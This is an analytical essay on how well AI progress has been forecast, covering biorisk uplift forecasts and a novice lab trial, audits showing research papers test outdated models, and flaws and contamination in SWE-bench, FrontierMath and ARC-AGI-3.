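The LEAP panel had recent scores to start from, but participants in another survey had to forecast the result of a comparison nobody had yet made. In that survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers then measured how human teams did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 already matched the top team by April 2025.

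The forecast was off by at least five years, but the error is partly excusable. The participants answered before OpenAI released o3 to the public, and without a measured human score they couldn't tell how close earlier models had come to human performance.

The experts did think the test mattered in practice. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. In forecasting a five-fold rise, they assumed that a model's ability to answer test questions would help people do something in the world.

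The nonprofit Active Site tested that assumption more directly in a laboratory trial and published the results in February 2026. It randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, and the other could use the internet and several models available in the summer of 2025. Each participant had eight weeks and very little instruction. The main measure was the share who completed all three core laboratory tasks.

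Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| Who forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
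| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the group with models did slightly worse. About five of the 76 people without models succeeded, compared with about four of the 77 with them. Because these numbers are so small, a rough 95% range for the effect of the models runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. This range excludes the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians, but it includes a near doubling of the success rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that most forecasters expected too much, though it only weakly supports the conclusion that the models made no difference.

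Part of the error was unrelated to AI. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed without a language model, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters' predictions were the closest for both groups, although they had done worse than experts on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Parry and colleagues caution that these comparisons rest on few people and a single trial.

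When the forecasters learned the result, they sharply lowered their forecasts. For a repeat with 2026 models, their median prediction for the group with language models was 7%, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. They expected only 11% in 2030. One participant in a group of 77 accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the forecasters agreed closely on a very uncertain quantity. They may have been right to rely on the only measurement they had, but it described models from mid-2025. If newer models help much more, the new forecasts will be too low, whereas the earlier ones were too high. The forecasters revised their estimates of the wider risk much less. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

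### How a high score can have little practical effect

The virology survey underestimated a test score, while most forecasts of the trial overestimated a practical effect. These errors are compatible because the test and the trial measured different things. On the test, the model answers written questions. In the trial, a novice had to recognise a problem, describe it well, judge the model's reply and carry out the work by hand, then repeat this for the other tasks before time ran out. A model can get much better at answering questions while the novice still fails at another step.

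A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job has three parts, a novice has a 40% chance of completing each, and the chances are independent. The novice completes the whole job with probability

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

If AI help doubles the chance of success on one part to 80% and does nothing for the others, the chance of completing the whole job rises from 6.4% to 12.8%. Even if the help makes that part certain, the total is only 16%. These figures are invented, and the real tasks were probably not independent, but most jobs that need several different skills work this way. Someone who sees the one part improve from 40% to 100% will greatly overestimate the chance of completing the whole job.

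AI's practical benefit can also rise sharply once it overcomes the last obstacle, so a small benefit now is a poor guide to the benefit later. If a job has three parts and AI already does two of them perfectly, raising its success rate on the third from 10% to 90% also raises its success rate on the whole job from 10% to 90%. That would surprise someone who had seen little practical benefit for years.

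Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. A model could qualify for the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had underestimated such help and that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the standard. The novice trial, which used earlier models, gives some reason to doubt that this help would let beginners finish the work. A forecaster can underestimate a company's risk rating and still overestimate how often beginners succeed in a laboratory.

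### The case against extrapolating from present abilities

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that people who extrapolate from AI's current abilities and rate of improvement will usually underestimate it, because they imagine future systems as better versions of present ones. In his view, the most important changes come when AI starts doing things it previously could not do at all. He points to a table of important AI abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, which includes none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

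His main target is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Language models can affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Automating them is worth the cost for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Savings of about 15% on the total cost of each automated task raise its productivity by 1 / 0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%.
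4. The effect on the whole economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a somewhat improved language model. But the 20% is the share that present systems can affect, and he expects that share to grow greatly over a decade. If the share doubled and nothing else changed, the estimate would double too.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, he prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them with a certain amount of computing. Developers can already match his estimate of the computing that a brain uses, so what they lack is a good enough learning algorithm. He supposes that finding one could take anywhere from the amount of computing used so far, which is at most about 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats each tenfold step in between as equally likely to be the one that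 succeeds. If spending on computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 steps, a 20% chance of human-level AI, which he halves to 10% in case the model is wrong. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The calculation depends heavily on treating every step as equally likely, which he justifies only by the lack of a better assumption.

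Erdil still thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and that it suits the next few years better than the next ten. The test results partly fit this view. Forecasts were too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had solved one problem in 15, and for FrontierMath before o3, when the best score was 2%. They were too high for SWE-bench, where the best score was already 72%. But they were also too low for Cybench, where the starting score was 35%. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because forecasters failed to extend the trend. The error in the experts' forecast of time horizons also came more from an old baseline than from any new ability.

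The usual reply is that rising test scores exaggerate how useful AI has become. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A score above the human standard on RE-Bench therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace researchers. Epoch AI also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The novice trial fits this remark, but revenue doesn't, because it grew nearly five-fold in a year and exceeded the forecasts of people unusually optimistic about AI. Customers presumably pay because they find the systems useful, although some may be paying to experiment.

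The argument and the reply can both be right, since the argument is about what future systems will be able to do and the reply is about what present scores mean. Erdil himself has argued that human-level AI is decades away, according to Epoch AI. Someone who thinks test scores measure only a small part of what matters can expect them to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take a long time.

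### Whether forecasters systematically underestimate AI

The most striking errors were all underestimates, partly because underestimates can be exposed sooner. A forecast of 14% for 2026 is proved wrong as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast that is too high could still come true until the year ends, because a better model might appear. Similarly, a prediction that AI will match virologists after 2030 is proved wrong as soon as AI matches them earlier, while an overly optimistic prediction of 2027 can't be proved wrong until 2028. The LiveCodeBench Pro and virology errors came to light early in this way, as did the near miss on time horizons. A list of forecasts that have already proved wrong will therefore contain many more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often.

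Questions that are settled on a fixed date give a fairer sample. In the 2022 tournament, AI progress exceeded expectations on all four questions, though these were closely related. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters underestimated scores on two benchmarks, overestimated them on one and were close on two. They underestimated revenue but overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers and technology as the country's biggest problem, predicting 2% when the result was 0.6%.

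The record for MATH in 2023 is also mixed. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a community median of 76.3%. The result was 69.6%, just below the middle half of the community's forecast (70.7 to 79.5%). *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents 2023 as another year of underestimates, but it also reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast by Jacob Steinhardt, the professor who ran the original contest, which means he expected a slightly higher score. His forecast for MMLU was slightly too low.

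Some groups have underestimated AI progress more consistently than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers made better forecasts in the second year of Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Experts and superforecasters differed in the same way in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters built their records mainly on geopolitics, where things often stay as they are. The habit of expecting little change may have misled them on AI, though it probably helped them in the novice trial, where very little changed.

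The evidence suggests that people, especially those outside the field, tend to underestimate AI test scores, but it does not support adding a fixed correction to every forecast. Raising all the forecasts would have made those for Cybench and revenue more accurate and those for SWE-bench and the novice trial less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

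## Research papers that test superseded models

By the time Active Site published its laboratory trial with novices, developers had released stronger models than those it tested, so the result no longer described what current AI could do for a beginner. Much research on AI has this problem, because a study can take a year or more and developers release new models every few weeks or months. Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Two groups that audited the research literature in 2026 found that papers typically test models well behind the best ones and that the gap is growing, but neither group repeated any of the studies to see whether newer models would have changed the conclusions.

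### The distance between tested models and the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or programming, and gave a numerical result. For each paper they took the strongest model tested and calculated

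gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the paper's model

where ECI stands for the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the frontier.

The gap between the models tested in papers and the frontier grew by about 4 points a year, because the tested models improved only about two-thirds as fast. The growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, which is the distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It fell to 2.21 in 2024, when GPT-4 had become the most common choice and was still close to the best, then rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 and early 2026.

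Delay does not explain all of the gap. In 4,014 papers, the researchers tested a model even though its developer had already released a stronger one, with the two releases no more than 90 days apart. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. Cost and access may explain these choices, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure either.

### How missing test dates affect the estimate

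The formula needs the date of each test. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for this date, but only 18.4% gave it. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress at the frontier.

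One explanation is that 180 days is too short. If a test took place earlier, the best model available at the time was weaker, and the gap was smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other assumptions, keeping the real dates where they had them:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
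| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

If the delay is a year, the estimate for all papers nearly matches the one for dated papers. In that case, researchers mostly chose fairly recent models and then took a long time to publish.

The papers that state a date may also be unrepresentative. Medical papers state one far more often than programming papers (28% against 5%), and authors who record the date may take more care in choosing a model. The papers with readable full texts came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and 2024 had the smallest gaps. Applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 dated papers would help separate these explanations. If their median rose to about 10 points, the assumption would be the main problem.

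The missing dates matter more for explaining the gap than for judging how outdated a paper is when it appears. A reader on publication day wants to compare the tested model with the best model on that day, whenever the test took place. The first row of the table comes closest to this comparison and shows the largest gap.

A second assumption makes the gap look larger than it is. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on a series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in 2025. They found a more specific name in the full text of 189 such papers. The assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Treating every unspecified "ChatGPT" as the best OpenAI model available in the product at the time lowers the median gap for all papers to 2.21 points. Excluding the papers with an unspecified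 "ChatGPT" gives a median of 7.49 points.

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, with plausible medians between about 2 and 15 points. Some gap is expected, since nobody can test a public model that is better than the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor concede that their statistical test for a gap above zero was almost certain to find one.

### The growing lag in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how old the models named in medical papers were when the papers were published. They collected 11,628 records covering January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, an index of medical research, and used software to search the titles and abstracts for the names of 53 model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude. For the 5,775 records where the software found a name, they counted the quarters between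 the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Part of that rise would have happened even if researchers had changed nothing. Once a developer abandons a model family, the family ages by one quarter every quarter, and so does the lag of new papers that test it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated how the mean would have risen if every family had kept its 2023 share of the papers:

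mean lag with fixed shares = Σ (2023 share of family) × (mean lag of papers on that family)

Suppose half of all papers test an abandoned family, and the other half test one whose developer updates it often enough to keep its lag at one quarter. With fixed shares, the overall mean rises by half a quarter every quarter. If the real mean rises by only 0.2, researchers have offset 60% of the drift by moving to newer families. In the medical papers, the mean would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter with fixed shares, and it actually rose by 0.329. The share of the drift that researchers offset is

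1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

with a 95% range of 50 to 65%. Without the moves to newer models, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. To keep it constant, researchers would have had to offset all of the drift.

The software made some papers look more outdated than they were. It counted every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, a family it treated as abandoned since early 2023. A paper from spring 2026 that named only ChatGPT therefore got a lag of 13 quarters, whatever model the researchers had used. About a third of the records with a lag named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. The list of release dates also stopped at the end of 2025, so a paper published in spring 2026 could not have a lag below two quarters.

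Another rule made papers look more current. If an abstract said only "GPT-4", the software assumed the latest version available at publication. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed the earliest version instead, the lag grew about twice as fast. The lag also grew, though more slowly, among papers on model families that still received releases in 2024 or later. This group excludes papers that named only ChatGPT. The lag has probably widened, but 18 months is a rough figure.

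### Why randomised trials test older models

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use an AI system or not, are the best way to find out whether the system helps. In the medical audit, the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62%) tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% for preprints.

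Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag more than other studies because researchers choose old models, a choice they could change, and not because trials take one to two years from design to publication. When they compared only the papers on model families still in development, the 22 remaining trials lagged no more than other studies did (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with a range from −0.50 to 0.55).

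Their method can't support that conclusion, because it hides most of the delay it is supposed to detect. They illustrate the method with a trial published in the second quarter of 2026 that names GPT-4. The software treats the model as GPT-4.1, the latest member of the family, and gives the trial a lag of four quarters. If the trial actually used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, the true lag would be 13 quarters. Any two papers that name the same family and appear in the same quarter get the same lag, so a GPT-4 preprint published that quarter would also get four, even if the test was run the week before.

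The time it takes to run and publish a trial can also explain why so many trials tested discontinued families. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but the trial counts among the 62% if it was published in 2025. Some of the 36 trials may also have used a newer model under the name ChatGPT. The 62% figure is good evidence that published trials provide little information about current models, but it may reflect both slow work and outdated choices of model. Trial registrations, which researchers normally file before they begin, could show which model was current when each team made its choice.

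### From one model to "AI"

An outdated test would mislead fewer people if its summary included the model's name and how the researchers had used it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (range 47.3–57.9%) instead state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. They corrected DeepSeek's count of about 42% because the model had missed roughly a quarter of such abstracts in a sample that two people also read. In that sample, the share rose from 42% for papers from 2022–2024 to 60% for papers from 2025–2026. Some of these papers tested many leading models, which gave good grounds for generalising, but the audit counts them together with papers that tested a single weak model.

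Papers omit settings even more often. Many recent models can reason before answering, as R1 does, and users can often switch this mode on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts specify the setting used. The full-text figure is more worrying because a methods section, unlike an abstract, has plenty of room for settings.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary clinical study to show how a result can lose its conditions. The version below adds invented numbers and dates:

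| Stage | Statement | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, March 2025 | GPT-4o mini, with one short instruction and no tools or web search, correctly diagnosed 58% of 200 written cases, while doctors diagnosed 75% | |
| Abstract, January 2026 | Language models diagnose less accurately than doctors | The model, its settings and the test date |
| Headline, the same week | AI fails at diagnosis | The comparison with doctors, and the restriction to language models |
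| Policy report, 2027 | AI cannot diagnose patients, according to a 2026 study | That the result describes one past test, not a permanent limit |

The test used a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released in July 2024, but readers of the policy report will probably assume that it describes the AI of 2026 or 2027. Reports of favourable results can also leave out the test conditions. If a leading model with search tools matches doctors in an experiment and the headline credits "AI", a hospital may expect the same performance from a cheaper product without those tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace any real result through such a chain, so their audit doesn't show how often this happens.

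### Whether an outdated result is wrong

A result from a superseded model may still hold for newer ones. If an old model could do a task, a newer one usually can too, and a weakness may persist through several generations. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a model's distance from the frontier doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is false.

They tested one consequence of the idea that old models cause false negative results. If many papers reported that AI failed only because they used weak models, papers with negative conclusions should have used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Instead, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to it, though the difference could be chance (the range is from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). This is some evidence against a strong effect, but not good evidence that lag is harmless, because researchers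 may give stronger models harder tasks, which would hide the effect.

To illustrate how badly a poor test could understate ability, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software faults. They then lower it to 9.9% in nine steps, using older or smaller models and poorer settings. Six of the steps are estimates from other comparisons, so the final figure is only a guess.

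### Studies that repeated old tests

The direct way to find out whether an old result still holds is to repeat the test on a newer model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports both the original and repeated results of a test that asked models to apply rules with chains of exceptions. An earlier version of the study had found that models confused two separate exemptions. When the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt format and harness, GPT-5.4 got all 74 cases right. Anyone still citing the original failure would be underestimating current models.

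The weakness had not entirely disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of 20 harder cases, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. One failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Several of the study's other scores for leading models did not replicate just six weeks later, even with the same prompt and harness, so a change in a score over time isn't necessarily due to a new generation of models.

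Rerunning a benchmark can also change more than the model under test. *CARE-MH* (2026) describes a rerun of mental-health benchmarks that use language models as judges. On one benchmark, replacing the judges with newer models mostly changed scores by less than 0.05, while replacing the models under test changed several measures substantially. On another, newer judges gave consistently lower scores to the same answers. If researchers had updated both the judges and the tested models on that benchmark, a better model could have appeared worse than its predecessor. A fair comparison needs the same judge for old and new answers, which is possible only if someone has kept the old answers.

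Often nobody can repeat the original test, because the developer has withdrawn the model. For *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), runs on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to finish before Anthropic retired it. Part of the replication alone took more than 3,000 requests. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its original study were no longer available by mid-July 2026.

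That study also shows why a repeat can matter even when no newer model is involved: the original test may have been faulty. Its first version described the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as structurally inaccessible. The researchers now think their own software was probably at fault, because it gave up after 60 seconds and recorded any slower answer as a failed connection. They can't confirm this because the models no longer exist.

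These reruns show that a reported failure can disappear, and that a score can change because of the judge or the software, not only the model. There are too few reruns to estimate what share of the 18,574 papers would reach a different conclusion today.

### Better reporting and replaceable models

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, how and when the authors accessed it, whether the developer offered a stronger version, and what they compared it with. It also covers reasoning mode, tools, prompts, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. Three items would be compulsory: the version, the reasoning setting, and whether the paper's claims are about the frontier, a model in ordinary use or a particular class of model. Journals would reject a paper that omitted any of these that applied to it. Authors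 would usually need about two sentences to report these. In the invented study, they could write, "We tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning mode. The results describe a low-cost model, not the best available."

Those two sentences still omit the test date, which is on the full list but not compulsory. This is strange, since missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in the audit. A separate specification for the same checklist makes the version and the date compulsory instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two. The date should be compulsory, because developers can change a model without changing its name.

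Papers can easily include the date each model was tested. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports results for six models tested in August 2026 separately from those for five newer ones tested in September, so readers can see what each set could do and whether the newer models did better. The researchers also asked each model every question 30 times, which helps to distinguish an improvement from ordinary variation.

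Reporting rules alone may not be enough. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, already requires the version of the algorithm, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail for only half of the 58 trials. Their claim that half of the trials cannot be traced to a particular version goes too far, because they looked only at titles and abstracts, and the full reports may give the version more often. They want journals to enforce the existing standards when authors submit a paper. Better reporting would tell readers how old a result is, but it would not by itself put newer models in the studies. Gringras and Salahshoor also want research funders to pay for access to stronger models.

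Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose the newest model when they register a trial and adapt from there, or design the trial so that they can replace the model while it runs. The second design would measure the effect of giving doctors an up-to-date assistant rather than one particular product, so the result might stay useful after the first model was gone.

Replacing the model during a trial makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the first model raises the share of correct diagnoses by 4 percentage points, its replacement raises it by 10, and each serves half of the patients. The average gain is 7 points, which isn't the effect of either model. Researchers can report the two separately, but each estimate then uses only half the patients, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as large. They would also need to keep randomly assigning some patients to a group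 without AI throughout the trial, to avoid crediting the new model with the effects of other changes in care.

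## Benchmarks that stopped separating strong systems

Adding a newer model to a study helps only if the test can still measure it. In 2026, three well-known benchmarks largely stopped measuring strong models reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, unfair tests lowered scores and memorized answers raised them. FrontierMath Tier 4 contained so many errors that Epoch AI changed the problems between the first score and the last. On ARC-AGI-3, one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

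### SWE-bench: unfair tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix problems in real software. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task comes from a problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It never sees the two sets of tests used to grade its work. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit for the task only if it passes every test.

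Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required a detail the model had no way of knowing. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests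 checked for things the description did not mention. One description mentioned a single problem, but the tests also checked whether two others had been fixed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct repairs are much more common in that group because they cause failures. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit, so their tests accept at least one solution, though some may be too easy to pass.

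If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% solves about 404 tasks, which would be 97% of the sound ones. The best models would then have almost reached the maximum score, and the slow rise in scores would not be evidence that progress had slowed.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and OpenAI suspected contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. In one case, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description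 for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

If 31 of a model's 404 solutions were for faulty tasks and came from memory, it would have solved 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89% instead of 97%, and it might have remembered some of those too. OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Its evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement.

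In February 2026, an assessor who still relied on the 74.9% score would have thought the best models failed a quarter of such repairs. An assessor who took the 80.9% score at face value would have thought they still failed a fifth and had hardly improved. Both would have blamed the models for many failures that the tests caused, without accounting for answers the models had remembered.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated check flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged to be broken. A separate group of engineers judged 249 of the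 286 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 public tasks are broken, though the reviewers may have missed faults in tasks that the automated check did not flag.

If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score above about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. A model could also have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. OpenAI had found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in its predecessor.

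An assessor who kept relying on the 23.3% score would still have been badly out of date. The tasks had the same faults throughout, so faults alone cannot explain the 57-point rise, although growing contamination might explain part of it. The 80.3% score is also unreliable, because the scoring counted some incomplete repairs as successes and some correct ones as failures.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: a different set of problems

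FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and several days for the hardest. Models can run code while they work, and they submit answers that a program can check. Tier 4, the most difficult part, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives OpenAI's o4-mini the best score that month. Its 6.3% matches three of the 48 private problems.

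In September 2026 OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The company's launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. But Astra and o4-mini took different versions of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI released a new version a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of problems across all tiers, and in 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, or 38%.

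A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from backlist, reports that correcting the errors raised scores but left the ranking of the models much the same. Part of the gap between 6.3% and 97.6% must therefore come from the correction.

The faulty problems probably account for only a small part of the gain. If all 19 were private and o4-mini could get no credit for any of them, it solved three of the 29 sound problems, or about 10%. A fairer starting figure is therefore between 6 and 10%, and the gain is still close to 90 points. The errors would have affected the scores of stronger systems much more. On the same assumption, even a perfect model would have scored only 29 out of 48, or 60%, on the original problems. An assessor who kept using them might have concluded that AI had reached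 its limit in mathematics.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 it also allowed models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because more and more models were running out. It retested some recent strong models under the new limit. If o4-mini ran out of tokens in July 2025, its score understated what it could do.

A more serious suspicion is that OpenAI's models had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, with their solutions. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. If training on the answers had raised the scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved five of those 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 it could not have seen (50%). The 20 may be easier, but the result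 is good evidence against a large effect. The evidence is stronger for Astra, whose 97.6% score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version. Even if all seven problems Epoch AI removed came from the 20, Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13.

An assessor still relying on the July 2025 score 14 months later would have believed that AI could hardly do research-level mathematics. The new score measures only how well AI solves problems with a definite answer that a program can check. Mathematicians also have to choose questions and prove general results, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do nearly everything they do.

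The new score is also too high to say much about how Astra compares with a better model. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem, independently, its chance of solving at least 40 out of 41 is

0.95⁴¹ + 41 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 39%

A model that fails one such problem in 20 could easily get the same score as one that fails one in 1,000.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The model plays games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to work them out by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each level of a game as

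level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the model needed. Later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

A model that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would score only 11%, so the score is not the share of games a model wins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the model as solving fewer than one game in ten, which doesn't follow from that score. It also says that humans reliably score above 90%. ARC Prize does say that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

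Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize then changed the human baseline from the second-best player to one nearer the middle. Its April 2026 paper gives the best launch score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 0.25% in March. The easier baseline can't fully explain the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell.

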